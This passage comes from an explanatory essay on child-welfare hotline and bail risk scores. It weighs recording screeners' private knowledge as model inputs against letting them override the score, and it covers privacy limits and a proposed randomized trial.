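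Recording private information also reduces privacy. A screener may forget a remark about the boy's mother by the end of the week, but a record of it in the county's data warehouse could raise the family's score years later. Patients and callers may say less if they know a computer will score their answers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, which is hard to reconcile with recording a caller's hesitation just to find out whether it predicts anything.

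### Inputs compared with overrides

Whether to record a fact or let a person act on it depends mostly on how common the fact is and whether anyone knows what it means.

| What the person knows | As an elicited input | As a reason to override |
|---|---|---|
| The caller describes an untreated injury | Works well if it comes up often, and an investigator can check it | Works if the screener knows roughly how much it raises the risk |
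| The caller hesitates | Can show over time whether hesitation predicts anything | Leaves the screener to guess |
| A relative came to stay last week | Works if the form asks about visitors | Works immediately, without a form |
| A clerk merged two families' files | Fails, because there is no box and there are no past cases | Works well |
| The defendant is the only person looking after his sick mother | Could distort a prediction of risk if the judge uses it to get him released | Lets the judge consider an aim that the model leaves out |

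An agency can use both methods if the screener records her answers first, then sees the score, and then overrides it only for a reason that had no box. The software should list her answers beside the score so that she doesn't count the injury twice. If many screeners give the same reason for overriding, such as a father in jail who has no contact with the family, the agency can add a box for it and learn its weight from later cases.

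Each new box gives the model more of what screeners know, so overrides have less to add. After adding some boxes, the agency could repeat Alur and colleagues' swap test on pairs of cases with the same records and the same boxes ticked. If screeners' decisions no longer predicted outcomes within those pairs, the score would already include their useful private information, and the agency could limit overrides to emergencies and data errors.

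Neither the CONCERN trial nor the X-ray study compared the two methods directly. A hotline could compare them by having all its screeners fill in the same boxes and choosing at random whose answers go into the score. The other screeners would see a score based only on the records and could override it as they do now. Researchers could then use hospital records, as in Colorado, to see which group's decisions left fewer children hurt.
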